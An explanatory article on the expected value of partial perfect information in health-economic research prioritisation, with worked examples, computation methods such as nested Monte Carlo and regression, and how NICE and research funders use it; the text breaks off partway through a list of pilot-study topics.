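# Expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) in research prioritization

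## What EVPPI measures, with a worked example

The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI), a measure from decision theory, is how much a decision would improve, on average, if the decision maker first learned the exact values of some uncertain quantities while the others stayed uncertain. No study can do better than reveal the exact values of the quantities it investigates, so EVPPI is an upper limit on the value of research into them. Most work on the measure comes from health economics, where analysts use it to compare possible studies of a treatment before anyone pays for them.

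Suppose a health system has to decide whether to adopt a new treatment, but is unsure how much it improves health or how much it costs to deliver. A medical research funder can pay for one study, either a clinical trial to measure the health gain or a costing study in a few hospitals to measure the cost. The funder wants to know which study would improve the health system's decision more, and whether either is worth its price.

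### Net benefit, priors and the formula

To compare an option's health benefits with its cost, health economists express both in money. They measure health in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health or its equivalent, such as two years at half of full health. The threshold is the amount a health system is willing to pay for one QALY. An option's net benefit is the QALYs it yields times the threshold, minus its cost. An option with a positive net benefit relative to current care is worth more than it costs.

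The QALY gain and the cost are both uncertain inputs to this calculation. For each input, the analyst specifies a prior, which is a probability distribution describing what people believe about the input before any new research. The decision-maker then picks the option with the highest expected net benefit, which is the average net benefit weighted by the probabilities in the priors. This rule suits a risk-neutral decision-maker, who cares about the average result and not the spread around it.

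With those pieces in place, the definition is:

EVPPI(X) = E_X[max_d E(NB_d | X)] − max_d E(NB_d)

Here X is the input, or group of inputs, that research would reveal; d is a decision option; NB_d is the net benefit of that option; and E is an expected value. The right-hand term, max_d E(NB_d), is the highest expected net benefit among the options on present evidence, which is what the decision-maker can expect by choosing today. In the other term, E(NB_d | X) is the expected net benefit of option d once X is known, averaged over the inputs that remain uncertain. The max_d in front of it selects the best option given X, which may differ from today's choice. Because X is not yet known, E_X averages the result over the possible values of X, weighted by their prior probability. The difference between the two terms is the expected gain from choosing after learning X instead of before. *Estimating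 Multiparameter Partial Expected Value of Perfect Information* (Strong, Oakley and Brennan, 2013) builds up the same expression step by step under the name "partial EVPI".

EVPPI is closely related to two other measures. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the expected gain from learning every uncertain input before deciding. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the expected gain from one particular study, with a given design and sample size, which narrows the uncertainty without removing it. *Value of information analytical methods* (Rothery, Strong and Koffijberg, 2020), a good-practice report for health economists, adds a fourth measure, the expected net benefit of sampling, which is EVSI minus the cost of the study. Research funders need EVPPI because real studies inform only some of the inputs. As *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information in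 Practice* (2019) points out, a clinical trial informs clinical outcomes but may collect nothing about costs.

All of these measures come from statistical decision theory. *Decision frameworks for restoration & adaptation investment*, a paper on the Great Barrier Reef, traces them to Raiffa and Schlaifer's work at Harvard in 1961. Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2019), in *Value of Information*, also credit those two with first setting out the concepts in detail. Researchers later began using EVPPI to find out which inputs a decision is sensitive to. According to Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, Felli and Hazen proposed this use in the late 1990s, and Pörn proposed the same measure for safety assessment around the same time. It became much more widely used in medicine than in engineering.

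### One treatment, two uncertain inputs

Suppose the new treatment gains either 0.30 or 0.05 QALYs per patient compared with current care, and costs either £2,000 or £4,000 more. Each value has a probability of one half, and the two inputs are independent, so each of the four possible combinations has a probability of one quarter. The threshold is £20,000 per QALY. Current care is the baseline, with a net benefit of zero.

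| QALY gain | Extra cost | Net benefit of adopting | Best choice | Net benefit of best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | £2,000 | £4,000 | adopt | £4,000 |
| 0.30 | £4,000 | £2,000 | adopt | £2,000 |
| 0.05 | £2,000 | −£1,000 | keep current care | £0 |
| 0.05 | £4,000 | −£3,000 | keep current care | £0 |

On present evidence, the expected net benefit of adopting is £500, the average of the third column. This is above zero, so the health system should adopt. Adopting would be a mistake in the two states where the gain is only 0.05, but the health system cannot tell whether it is in one of them.

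A decision-maker who knew both inputs would make the best choice in every state and expect £1,500, the average of the last column. The EVPI is therefore £1,500 − £500 = £1,000 per patient.

Now suppose the funder can reveal only the effect. The cost remains uncertain, with an average of £3,000. If the gain is 0.30 QALYs, worth £6,000, the health system adopts, for an expected net benefit of £3,000. If the gain is 0.05 QALYs, worth £1,000, adopting would lose £2,000 on average, so the system keeps current care, for a net benefit of zero. The average of £3,000 and zero is £1,500. Adopting without further information has an expected net benefit of £500, so the EVPPI of the effect is £1,000. This equals the EVPI because, once the health system knows the effect, learning the cost would not change its decision.

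To calculate the EVPPI of the cost alone, we use the average gain of 0.175 QALYs, which is worth £3,500. If the cost is £2,000, the net benefit is £1,500 and the health system adopts the treatment. If the cost is £4,000, adopting would give a net benefit of −£500, so the health system rejects the treatment and the net benefit is zero. The average of £1,500 and zero is £750, compared with £500 from adopting without learning the cost, so the EVPPI is £250. Partial knowledge can have positive value on average and still lead to a worse choice in a particular case. A health system that learned only that the cost was £4,000 would reject the treatment, and half the time it would be wrong, since the gain might be 0.30 QALYs. The EVPPI already accounts for such errors.

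These EVPPIs apply only to this decision at this threshold. Raising the threshold to £25,000 increases the expected net benefit of adopting to £1,375 and reduces the EVPPI of the effect to £875. The EVPPI of the cost falls to zero, because even if the treatment costs £4,000, its expected net benefit is £375 and the health system would still adopt it. Both EVPPIs are highest at a threshold of about £17,100, where adopting and not adopting have the same expected net benefit. At that threshold, the EVPPI is £1,071 for the effect and £500 for the cost. The same pattern appears in real studies. In *Value of information analysis of an early intervention for subthreshold panic disorder*, the EVPI for the whole target population, with costs counted from the healthcare perspective, peaked at €141.2 million at a threshold of €18,900 per QALY, where the decision was most uncertain.

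### From one patient to a population

The same knowledge serves every patient the decision affects, so population EVPPI is the figure per patient multiplied by the number of those patients. Future patients are discounted, so they count for a little less each year. Suppose 10,000 patients a year will be eligible for ten years, with a discount rate of 3.5% a year from the second year on. The 100,000 patients then count as about 86,100. If the answers arrive at once, perfect knowledge of the effect is worth about £86 million, and perfect knowledge of the cost about £21.5 million.

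The result depends heavily on the horizon, which is a judgement about how long the decision will stay relevant. *Cost-effectiveness of a cardiac output-guided haemodynamic therapy algorithm in high-risk patients*, an evaluation of a way of managing patients during major surgery, used the same 3.5% rate but assumed that patients would benefit for five years. In the example, a horizon of five years instead of ten would cut the value of learning the effect to about £47 million. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, recommend testing how much the result depends on the assumed population size, because the true size is uncertain in practice.

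The funder can now compare the cost of each study with its EVPPI. A £90 million trial would fail this test, however well designed, because even a perfect answer is worth only £86 million. A £3 million costing study passes, but passing is necessary rather than sufficient to justify funding, because the study's expected value is its EVSI, which can be far below the EVPPI.

Suppose a trial in this example has an 80% probability of pointing to the correct effect. After a favorable result, adopting has an expected net benefit of 0.8 × £3,000 − 0.2 × £2,000 = £2,000. After an unfavorable result, it is −£1,000, so the health system keeps current care. The two results are equally likely, so the expected net benefit with the trial is £1,000 and the EVSI is £500, half of the EVPPI. If the trial were right only 60% of the time, its EVSI would be zero because an unfavorable result would be too weak to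 reverse the decision to adopt.

### What the measure can and cannot be

EVPPI is never negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore the research and choose as she would have without it. It cannot exceed EVPI, because learning everything includes learning X. Jackson and colleagues note in their guide that information has value only if it changes the decision, so EVPPI is zero whenever no possible value of X would change the choice, however uncertain X is.

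A wide prior therefore makes a large EVPPI more likely but does not guarantee one. *Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating* also lists how strongly the input influences net benefit and how uncertain the decision is. In the example, the treatment's cost has the same prior and reduces net benefit pound for pound at both thresholds. The EVPPI falls from £250 at one threshold to zero at the other only because the decision is less close.

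The priors above describe uncertainty about averages. Patients also differ from one another, and knowing the average effect exactly would not change that variation. The standard measures leave out the value of research that explains it, for instance by finding a marker that identifies the patients who respond. *A Unified Framework to Prioritize Population and Precision Health Research* (Wang, Pechlivanoglou and Heath, 2026) values research on average effects and research on differences between patients on the same scale. In its illustrative model of three treatment options, explaining those differences had the greatest value.

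### Why the values do not add up

In the example at the £20,000 threshold, learning the effect is worth £1,000 and learning the cost is worth £250, but learning both is worth only £1,000. Adding the two separate values therefore overstates the joint value by a quarter. The two pieces of information are partial substitutes because knowing the effect already prevents the mistakes that knowing the cost alone would prevent.

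The opposite also happens. Suppose a treatment has an expected net benefit of £1,000, and two independent inputs, A and B, can each move it up or down by £800 with even odds. Learning A alone leaves an expected net benefit of £1,800 or £200. Both are positive, so the health system adopts the treatment either way, and the EVPPI of A is zero. The same is true of B. But if both turn out badly, the net benefit is −£600, and a health system that knew this would refuse the treatment. That happens a quarter of the time, so learning A and B together is worth £150 per patient, or about £12.9 million for the population above.

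Samson, Wirth and Rickard (1989), in *The value of information from multiple sources of uncertainty in decision analysis*, found that the separate values of perfect information add up to the joint value only under certain conditions. For a large proportion of decision problems, the sum does not even approximate the joint value. When the joint value exceeds the sum, as with A and B, the values are called "superadditive". Keisler (2005), in *Additivity of Information Value in Two‐Act Linear Loss Decisions with Normal Priors*, derived the conditions for superadditivity in a simple class of two-option problems and noted that they are relevant to how an organization should divide its money for gathering information.

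This is why ranking inputs one at a time is unsafe. A funder who had money for two studies and worked down a list of single EVPPIs would fund the trial at £86 million and then the costing study at £21.5 million, although the costing study would add nothing after a perfect trial. A funder who used the list to discard topics that looked worthless would discard both A and B and lose £12.9 million of potential value. The documentation for BCEA, a software package that draws such rankings, describes the one-at-a-time plot as "not ideal" because the joint value is not a linear combination of the individual ones.

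One remedy is to compute EVPPI for the group of inputs that a single study would inform. Strong and colleagues observe that research often informs several related quantities at once, such as a set of relative risks, and a trial usually does. The joint EVPPI of those inputs is then the upper limit on the value of that trial.

The order of studies matters too. Griffin and Claxton (2007), in *Interpreting the Expected Value of Perfect Information About Parameters*, noted that an input with zero EVPPI by itself may have a high value as part of a sequence. Griffin, Welton and Claxton (2010), in *Exploring the Research Decision Space*, developed this point into a measure for sequential research. For example, if input A turns out well, input B cannot change the decision and the funder can stop. If A turns out badly, the expected net benefit drops to £200 and learning B becomes worth £300 per patient.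 If each study costs £8 million, commissioning both at the outset costs £16 million, more than the £12.9 million they are worth. Commissioning A first, and B only if A turns out badly, costs £12 million on average and yields the same £12.9 million, apart from any loss through delay.

### Moving the output and changing the decision

Analysts often judge an input's importance by how much the model's output changes when they vary it. In one-way sensitivity analysis, they set each input to a low and then a high value, and a "tornado plot" shows the resulting ranges in output as bars, ordered from longest to shortest. For the cost in the example, the bar would be £2,000 long at either threshold, but the cost's EVPPI is £250 at one threshold and zero at the other. Conversely, Jackson and colleagues warn in the guide that an input that looks unimportant in a one-way analysis may still be valuable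 to learn.

Straub and colleagues describe how geologists in Switzerland compared three possible sites for an underground store of nuclear waste. One criterion was the probability that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. Some uncertain factors may shift that probability substantially without changing which site is best, while others with a smaller effect may be more likely to change the ranking. Further study should focus on the factors that could change the ranking.

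The two approaches agree in one situation, when the task is only to report an estimate and the penalty for error is the square of the distance from the truth. EVPPI is then the expected reduction in the variance of the estimate, which is itself a standard measure of sensitivity. The guide by Jackson and colleagues contains a model that can be used either to report an estimate or to make a decision. It predicts how many strokes a city would avert each year by halving particle pollution from transport, with an average of 375 and a 95% interval from 118 to 806. Any narrowing of the interval is useful to someone who must report that number. But if an authority will act only if the policy averts more than 500 strokes a year, research that lowered the estimate from 375 to 250 would not change its decision. Research that raised the estimate to 550 would reverse the decision, for a gain equivalent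 to averting 50 strokes a year.

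## How EVPPI is computed

The worked example has only four possible states, so its EVPPI takes a few lines of arithmetic. Real decision models often have dozens of inputs, most with continuous priors, so analysts use simulation. Health economists usually have a suitable simulation already, called a probabilistic sensitivity analysis (PSA). They draw a value for every input from the priors, run the model, record the net benefit of each option, and repeat this thousands of times.

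The analyst can compute EVPI directly from the PSA sample by averaging the net benefit of the best option in each run, then subtracting the highest average net benefit of any single option. EVPPI is harder to compute because its formula has an average inside the maximum. This inner average is the expected net benefit of each option given X, and the analyst has to estimate it for every possible value of X. Methods for computing EVPPI differ mainly in how they estimate this inner average.

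### Nested Monte Carlo

The most direct method is nested Monte Carlo, which runs one simulation inside another:

1. Draw a value of X, the input or inputs of interest, from its prior.
2. Hold X at that value, draw the other inputs many times, run the model each time, and average the net benefit of each option.
3. Record the highest of these averages.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for many values of X, and average the recorded maxima.
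5. Subtract the highest expected net benefit on present evidence.

The outer loop draws values of X, and for each value the inner loop draws values of the other inputs. The number of model runs is therefore the number of outer draws times the number of inner draws per outer draw. Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio (2015), in *Estimating the Expected Value of Partial Perfect Information in Health Economic Evaluations*, cite a recommendation of about 10,000 draws in each loop, which makes 100 million runs. Models that simulate patients one at a time add a third layer. Strong and colleagues describe a typical case with 1,000 outer draws, 1,000 inner draws and 10,000 simulated patients for each inner draw, which makes 10^10 patient simulations (the paper prints 10^11).

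Nested Monte Carlo also tends to overestimate EVPPI. Each inner average contains random error, and taking the maximum favors options whose averages are too high by chance. In the worked example, the EVPPI of the cost is £250. Suppose the inner loop draws only one QALY gain for each cost. At a cost of £4,000, adopting the treatment has an expected net benefit of −£500, so the health system should reject it. But half the time the single draw is 0.30 QALYs, and the analyst records a maximum of £2,000 instead of zero. With one draw per cost, the estimated EVPPI averages £1,000, which is four times the true value and equal to the EVPI. With two draws it averages £625, and with ten it averages £313.

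The term subtracted in step 5 is also a maximum of averages. If the analyst estimates it from only a few runs, it too comes out high, which lowers the EVPPI estimate. *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information* (Goda, 2018) therefore concludes that the overall direction of the bias is hard to determine in general. In practice, a large PSA sample makes the error in the subtracted term small, which leaves the upward bias from the inner loop.

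More runs reduce these errors, but slowly. In ordinary Monte Carlo simulation, the error falls with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. Goda shows that nested Monte Carlo cannot reach this rate. With loops of equal size, the error falls with the fourth root, so halving it takes sixteen times as many runs, or about eight times as many with the best division of runs between the loops.

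Correlated inputs also complicate the inner loop. If a high response rate to a drug tends to go with a long response, the inner loop has to draw the duration of response from its distribution given the fixed response rate. When that distribution has no simple formula, the analyst has to run Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slower technique that samples a distribution step by step, for every outer draw. Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio (2017), in *A Review of Methods for Analysis of the Expected Value of Information*, did this for a model of influenza vaccination. The computation took about 55 minutes for each input, and the simulation error was still around 10% to 30% of the EVPPI.

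### Fixing the other inputs at their means

One shortcut is to replace the inner loop with a single model run in which every input except X takes its mean value. This is exact if net benefit is a sum of products of different inputs and the inputs are independent, because the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means. The worked example meets this condition, so the calculation for the effect could use the average cost of £3,000.

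The shortcut fails for ratios. Suppose a program's cost per person is 1 or 4 with equal probability, and its value is 1 divided by the cost. The mean value is 0.625, but the shortcut divides 1 by the mean cost of 2.5 and gives 0.4. A worse alternative, known to be worth 0.5, would look better than the program. This matters for charities because evaluators often compare them by benefit per dollar and analysts have used the shortcut for them.

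Setting inputs to their means also fails for many models with correlated inputs. Researchers often test EVPPI methods on a hypothetical choice between two drugs, with 19 uncertain inputs and a threshold of £10,000 per QALY. Each drug's main health benefit is the product of its response rate, the duration of the response, and the gain in quality of life for patients who respond. The response rates and durations are positively correlated, so the mean of their product is higher than the product of their means. Setting every input to its mean gives net benefits of £4,967 for the first drug and £5,405 for the second. *An Efficient Method for Computing Single-Parameter Partial Expected Value of Perfect Information* (Strong and Oakley, 2013) gives the correct figures, £5,057 and £5,585. The shortcut therefore puts the second drug's lead at £438 instead of £528.

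When inputs are correlated, the inner average may still have an exact formula, for instance if the inputs jointly follow a normal distribution. The analyst then needs only the outer loop.

### From sorting runs to regression

Even without such a formula, the analyst can often avoid the inner loop by reusing the PSA sample. A PSA of the worked example would include many runs with a cost of £4,000, and averaging the net benefit of adopting over those runs would give a figure close to −£500. When an input is continuous, no two runs share the same value, but the analyst can group runs whose values are close.

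Strong and Oakley turned this idea into a method for single inputs. They sort the PSA runs by the input of interest, cut the sorted list into blocks of equal size, and average the net benefit of each option within each block. They then take the highest average in each block, average these maxima, and subtract the highest average across all runs. The estimate is too high if the blocks are too small (with one run per block it equals the EVPI) and too low if they are too large (with a single block it is zero), but there is a wide safe range in between. For one input of the two-drug model, a million runs in blocks of 1,000 gave an EVPPI of £612.63, against a true value of £612.38. The method was about four times faster than nested Monte Carlo with the same number of runs, and about 800 times faster in a version of the model where the nested method needed Markov chain Monte Carlo.

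Sorting works for only one input at a time, but a study usually informs several. Strong and colleagues removed this limit by estimating the inner average with regression.

In each PSA run, the net benefit equals the expected net benefit given that run's value of X, plus an error caused by the values of the other inputs. The error has a mean of zero because it is a deviation from that expected value.

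The expected net benefit given X changes only when X changes, so it is a function of X. Writing this unknown function as g_d(X) for option d gives:

NB_d = g_d(X) + error

The PSA runs are therefore noisy observations of g_d, and the analyst can estimate it by fitting a flexible curve of net benefit against X. If ĝ_d is the fitted curve and x_n is the value of X in run n of N, then:

EVPPI(X) ≈ (1/N) Σ_n max_d ĝ_d(x_n) − max_d (1/N) Σ_n ĝ_d(x_n)

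Using the fitted values in both terms makes the estimate more precise, because their errors partly cancel.

Computing EVPPI for a choice between two options takes four lines of code in the statistical language R. The first three load a curve-fitting package, fit the difference in net benefit between the options against the inputs of interest, and extract the fitted values. The fourth replaces negative fitted values with zero, averages the results, and subtracts the average of the original fitted values, or zero if that average is negative.

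The regression method needs no new model runs, so a slow model does not slow it down. An analyst can use it on someone else's model, given a table of the sampled inputs and net benefits. Correlation between X and the other inputs is not a problem, because the PSA drew them together. If the model simulates individual patients, the method averages out the random variation between them before taking the maximum, so this variation does not push the estimate upward.

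*Efficient Estimation of the Value of Information in Monte Carlo Models* (Chávez and Henrion, 2013), a 1994 conference paper, had already used regression, fitting a linear equation to the value of each option. It assumed that the difference between the best two options was normally distributed, and calculated the value of information from the part of that distribution where the second-best option is better. The method was fast enough for a large model of military evacuations, but it handled only two options and missed any nonlinearity.

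### Splines and Gaussian processes

Strong and colleagues tested two kinds of flexible regression. The first, a generalized additive model, adds together smooth curves, usually one for each input of interest. Each curve is a spline, made of short polynomial pieces joined end to end. The fitting procedure penalizes excessive bending so that the curve does not follow the noise.

Fitting a separate curve to each input misses interactions between inputs. In the two-drug model, a higher response rate is worth more if each responder gains more quality of life. The analyst can fit a joint surface instead, but the number of coefficients grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With five coefficients for one input, a surface for six inputs has 5^6 = 15,625 coefficients, more than a PSA of 10,000 runs can support.

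Gaussian process regression assumes that similar values of X have similar expected net benefits. The analyst estimates from the data how quickly this similarity fades as the values move apart. The method can handle interactions among more inputs than splines can, but its computing time grows with the cube of the number of runs, which limits the sample to tens of thousands. The numerical search for the right degree of smoothness can also fail.

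The 2017 review by Heath and colleagues timed both methods on the influenza model. Splines with all interactions took 0.66 seconds for three inputs but 122 seconds for four. The review recommends splines for small groups of inputs and Gaussian processes for groups of more than about four. Heath and colleagues' 2015 paper had already described a faster way to fit a Gaussian process, by compressing the inputs into two dimensions and applying methods from spatial statistics. With 1,000 runs, it took 6 to 11 seconds for groups of 5 to 16 inputs, while the standard version took 14 to 470 seconds.

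Both kinds of regression can give a wrong answer without warning if the curve fits badly. The usual check is to plot the residuals, the differences between the net benefits and the fitted values. An S or U shape means the curve has missed part of the relationship, so the EVPPI estimate is biased.

### A test on the two-drug model

Strong and colleagues compared the methods on the two-drug model, where they could calculate the inner average exactly. The EVPI was £1,047 per patient. They first estimated the EVPPI of the two response rates, which a clinical trial could measure, with a limit of 10,000 model runs per method. They also ran a much larger nested simulation to find out how many runs nested simulation would need to match the regressions.

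| Method | Model runs | EVPPI of the response rates | Standard error | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inner average (reference) | 10 million | £248 | £0.14 | 1.3 hours |
| Nested, 100 outer × 100 inner | 10,000 | £223 | £49 | 0.07 seconds |
| Nested, 1,000 outer × 10 inner | 10,000 | £352 | £25 | 0.5 seconds |
| Nested, 10,000 outer × 1,000 inner | 10 million | £244 | £4 | 34 seconds |
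| Splines | 10,000 | £235 | £16 | 0.9 seconds |
| Gaussian process | 10,000 | £234 | £17 | 170 seconds |

With 10 inner draws, the nested estimate was more than £100 too high, mostly because of the upward bias. With 100 inner draws, the bias was much smaller, but only 100 outer draws remained and the estimate became very imprecise. Across the three groups of inputs tested, nested simulation needed about 10 million runs to match the bias and precision of the regressions with 10,000. The 10 million runs took only 34 seconds because the model is simple. In a second test, with a more complex model, 10 million nested runs took 1.8 hours and splines took about a second.

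The splines and the Gaussian process agree more closely with each other than with the reference value because they used the same 10,000 runs. Heath and colleagues (2015) applied three regressions to a different 10,000 runs of the same model and obtained £274, £277 and £278. A larger PSA would help correct such errors, but a better curve would do little.

The test also shows how a funder could use EVPPI to design a trial. If the trial also measured the quality of life of patients who respond, it would inform four inputs instead of two, and the EVPPI would rise from £248 to £841 per patient. For a population like the one in the earlier example, equivalent to about 86,100 patients after discounting, the upper limit on the trial's value would rise from about £21 million to £72 million. Adding quality-of-life questionnaires usually costs far less than this increase, so the funder should look closely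 at the larger design before paying for a trial that measures response alone.

The value increases because quality of life is the more important uncertainty in this decision. A change of one standard deviation in the first drug's quality-of-life gain moves its net benefit by about £2,100, four times the second drug's expected lead. This gain is the single input that Strong and Oakley valued at £612, and it is worth more than twice as much as both response rates together. Long-term follow-up to measure the duration of response has an EVPPI of £536. The funder cannot add this to the £841 because the sum would exceed the EVPI.

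### Multilevel Monte Carlo and newer methods

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Multilevel and Quasi Monte Carlo Methods* that regression becomes impractical when the inputs of interest are numerous or highly correlated, and that its error is hard to determine. Simulation lets the analyst control both bias and precision.

Multilevel Monte Carlo lets nested simulation run with much less computation. The analyst starts with a crude estimate based on very few inner draws, then estimates how much the answer changes each time the number of inner draws doubles. The later corrections take more computation per outer draw but vary little, so they need few outer draws. Most of the computation goes into the early levels, which use few inner draws.

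Giles and Goda (2017), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, reduced the variation further by splitting each set of inner draws into halves and comparing the average of the two halves' maxima with the maximum for the full set. If the same option is best in both halves, the correction is zero, so nearly all the nonzero corrections come from values of X at which the options are almost tied. If near-ties are rare and the options' expected net benefits move apart steadily as X moves away from a tie, halving the error takes only four times the computation, as in ordinary Monte Carlo. Under much weaker conditions, the computation needed grows only slightly faster.

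On the two-drug model, Giles and Goda obtained £248 for the response rates, £841 for the response rates and quality of life together, and £538 for the durations, using about a tenth of the computation of nested simulation. They still needed tens of millions of inner draws to bring the typical error below £1. The method therefore suits models that run quickly and decisions that require a precise answer. Correlated inputs remain a problem because the analyst still has to draw the other inputs conditional on X. Goda's version chooses the number of doublings at random and weights the results to remove the bias altogether.

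More recently, Chen, Naslidnyk and Briol (2025), in *Nested Expectations with Kernel Quadrature*, aim to get more information from each run by replacing the simple averages in both loops with weighted averages, with weights chosen to exploit smoothness in the model. For smooth problems with few inputs, they expect a few hundred or a few thousand runs to be as accurate as a million or more runs of nested Monte Carlo. On the two-drug model, their method was consistently more accurate than nested and multilevel simulation for the same number of runs, although taking a maximum breaks one of the smoothness conditions in their proof. Its advantage shrinks as the number of inputs grows, and the comparison did not include regression on a PSA sample. The method is most promising for a smooth model that is slow to run and has no PSA sample yet.

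*What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) gives exact algorithms for the value of perfect information in problems with a finite number of states and actions. The simplest one checks every possible strategy, so each additional decision point with two actions doubles the work. Regression remains a standard tool in health economics. *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information for Observational Studies* (2026) uses it to compute EVSI, regressing net benefit on summaries of simulated study data instead of on the inputs.

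Analysts rarely need to program these regressions themselves. The Sheffield Accelerated Value of Information tool (SAVI) is a website that calculates EVPPI from an uploaded PSA sample, using splines for groups of fewer than six inputs and Gaussian processes for larger groups. It is the easiest choice for analysts who do not write code. The R packages BCEA and voi offer more control over the regression, and voi also computes EVSI. In their 2017 review, Heath and colleagues advise care with SAVI on complex models, because by default it used only 250 runs to set the smoothness of a Gaussian process. They used 500 in their own analysis, which took about eight times as long but was more accurate.

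## How health systems use EVPPI to rank research

Once a decision model exists, regression lets an analyst compute EVPPI in seconds, so computing time is no longer the main obstacle to using it. How much EVPPI influences research spending depends on the institutions that make the decisions. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends which treatments the National Health Service (NHS) should adopt, and the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR) funds much of the research on them.

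### Adopting a treatment and funding research

The decision to adopt a treatment depends on its expected net benefit, while the value of further research depends on how much new evidence could improve that decision. In the worked example, the health system should adopt the treatment at once, but a funder should still consider a trial because the result could reverse the decision. For the same reason, a treatment that is poor value on present evidence may be worth testing in a trial.

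The two decisions still affect each other. Once doctors can prescribe a treatment freely, patients have less reason to join a trial in which half of them would not receive it. Adoption can also be expensive to reverse. Lovell, Barnish and colleagues (2025), in *NICE's early value assessment*, note that if the NHS stops using a device or digital product, it is unlikely to recover what it spent on training and new computer systems.

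The standard EVPPI formula leaves out the cost of reversing a decision. In the worked example, learning the effect is worth £1,000 per patient because half the time it prevents a loss of £2,000. If withdrawing the treatment cost the equivalent of £600 per patient, the saving would fall to £1,400 and the value of learning the effect to £700.

### What NICE asks for

In its methods manual, last updated in March 2026, NICE (2022) expects a model to show the probability that the decision would be different if the true cost-effectiveness were known. A value of information calculation also needs the size of the loss from a wrong decision. In the worked example, the probability is 50%. If every net benefit were ten times as large, it would still be 50%, but the EVPI would rise from £1,000 to £10,000 per patient.

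NICE treats calculating the value of information as optional. For devices, and for appraisals that cover several medicines, an independent academic group assesses the evidence, and NICE says this assessment "may include" an analysis of the value of reducing the uncertainties. Before recommending more research, a committee considers the potential value of the evidence to the NHS, how likely it is that someone will commission the study, and how long the results will take. A study's value in a formal analysis depends on the same considerations, but the committee can weigh them by judgement.

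Under managed access, NICE can let patients use a medicine while the company collects more evidence. The medicine must have a plausible chance of being cost-effective at its current price, and the new data must be obtainable within five years without undue burden. NICE also checks that the data are reasonably likely to be sufficient to support adoption. This check follows part of the logic of EVPPI, because the committee would otherwise refuse the medicine and only evidence in its favor can change that decision. But the conditions do not require NICE to compare the value of the data with the cost of collecting them.

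Devices and digital products have a similar route. In NICE's *Early-use HealthTech guidance assessments*, committees must list the uncertainties that are "worthwhile and feasible" to address, normally within three years. EVPPI would be a natural way to judge which are worthwhile, but Lovell and colleagues report that NICE does not require it and that assessors lack the time and expertise. Assessors have nine weeks to complete their report. Of the nine early assessments that NICE published or updated in the year to September 2025, only four used a new or adapted model of costs and effects, two contained cost analyses, and the other three had a conceptual model or a narrative summary.

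A ranking would be useful because research money is scarce. By May 2025, NICE had published 21 early assessments and recommended collecting more evidence after 19 of them. One round of public funding had supported seven research projects.

Analysts who calculate EVPPI can follow a good-practice report that Rothery and colleagues wrote for ISPOR, an international society for health economics and outcomes research. The CHEERS-VOI checklist covers how to report the results. Neither document requires NICE or a funder to ask for the analysis.

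### The new threshold

NICE's standard threshold is now £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, up from £20,000 to £30,000. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* dates the announcement to 1 December 2025 and notes that NICE had not formally raised the threshold since it was established in 1999. The new range applies to technology appraisals, including those already under way, but not to past decisions. NICE expects to approve three to five more medicines a year as a result.

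The change in threshold also alters the value of research. In the worked example, perfect knowledge of the effect was worth £65 million to £86 million across the old threshold range and is worth £54 million to £75 million across the new one. The value of research would rise for a treatment that used to be clearly too expensive but is now borderline. Funders should therefore recalculate rankings that used the old threshold, even without new evidence.

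### From a model to a study

A published case shows both the procedure and how easily it can go wrong. HIV drugs work well only if patients take them regularly. *Does directly administered antiretroviral therapy represent good value for money* (Uthman, Sutton and colleagues, 2018) compared giving patients each dose directly with letting them take the drugs on their own. The patients were in sub-Saharan Africa and at high risk of missing doses.

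They first built a model in which patients move each year between four stages of HIV infection, or die. Direct administration cost $10,300 more per patient and gained 1.23 QALYs, or about $8,400 per QALY. That is well above their threshold of $5,086, so on current evidence a health system should not adopt it. It was cost-effective in 1% of 10,000 PSA runs.

Next, they calculated EVPPI for groups of inputs. The table adds the type of study that could inform each group.

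| Inputs | Possible study | EVPPI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of direct administration | costing study | $1.71 million |
| Effectiveness of direct administration | randomized trial | $0.85 million |
| Quality of life at each stage | patient survey | zero |
| Rates of movement between stages | cohort study | zero |

A funder can drop the last two studies unless their inputs matter in combination with others. To be worth funding, the other two must cost less than their EVPPI. A costing study might, but a randomized trial large enough to settle the question could easily cost more than $0.85 million. Uthman and colleagues nevertheless recommended research on both cost and effectiveness, partly because they estimated the EVPI for the whole population at $492 million. But a study of one group of inputs can be worth no more than the EVPPI for that group, so the total is the wrong limit to use. Since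 a trial could measure cost and effectiveness together, the joint EVPPI of the two would be more useful, but they did not report it.

The $492 million is also hard to reconcile with their other results. They estimated the affected population at 1.6 million, which makes the EVPI about $307 per patient. If direct administration is the better choice only 1% of the time, it would have to be better by about $30,000 per patient in those cases. At their threshold, that is worth six QALYs, almost five times the average gain. The total would be more plausible if they had counted 1.6 million new patients in each year of their 50-year horizon, but that would inflate the result, because 1.6 million is their estimate of how many high-risk patients were already on treatment, and the same people would be counted again each year.

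To simplify the EVPPI calculation, they also assumed that the model was linear, but it is nonlinear because the treatment effect multiplies some transition probabilities and divides others, year after year. A funder should have the analysis redone before relying on any of these figures.

The last step is to design the study using EVSI, which Uthman and colleagues did not calculate. In the worked example, suppose the funder can choose between trials costing £10 million, £20 million and £40 million, which have an 80%, 90% and 95% probability of identifying the correct effect. Their EVSIs are £500, £750 and £875 per patient, or about £43 million, £65 million and £75 million for the population. Net of cost, the trials are worth £33 million, £45 million and £35 million. The £20 million trial is therefore the best choice, even though the £40 million trial is more reliable.

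### What happened when funders tried it

The first British test took place in the NHS Health Technology Assessment programme, which is now part of NIHR. The programme collected suggestions from NHS staff, professional bodies and the public, and panels of independent experts turned them into a ranked list. Claxton, Ginnelly and colleagues (2004), in *A pilot study on the use of decision theory*, added value of information analysis to this process for four topics:

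- screening for age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease
- manual therapy for asthma
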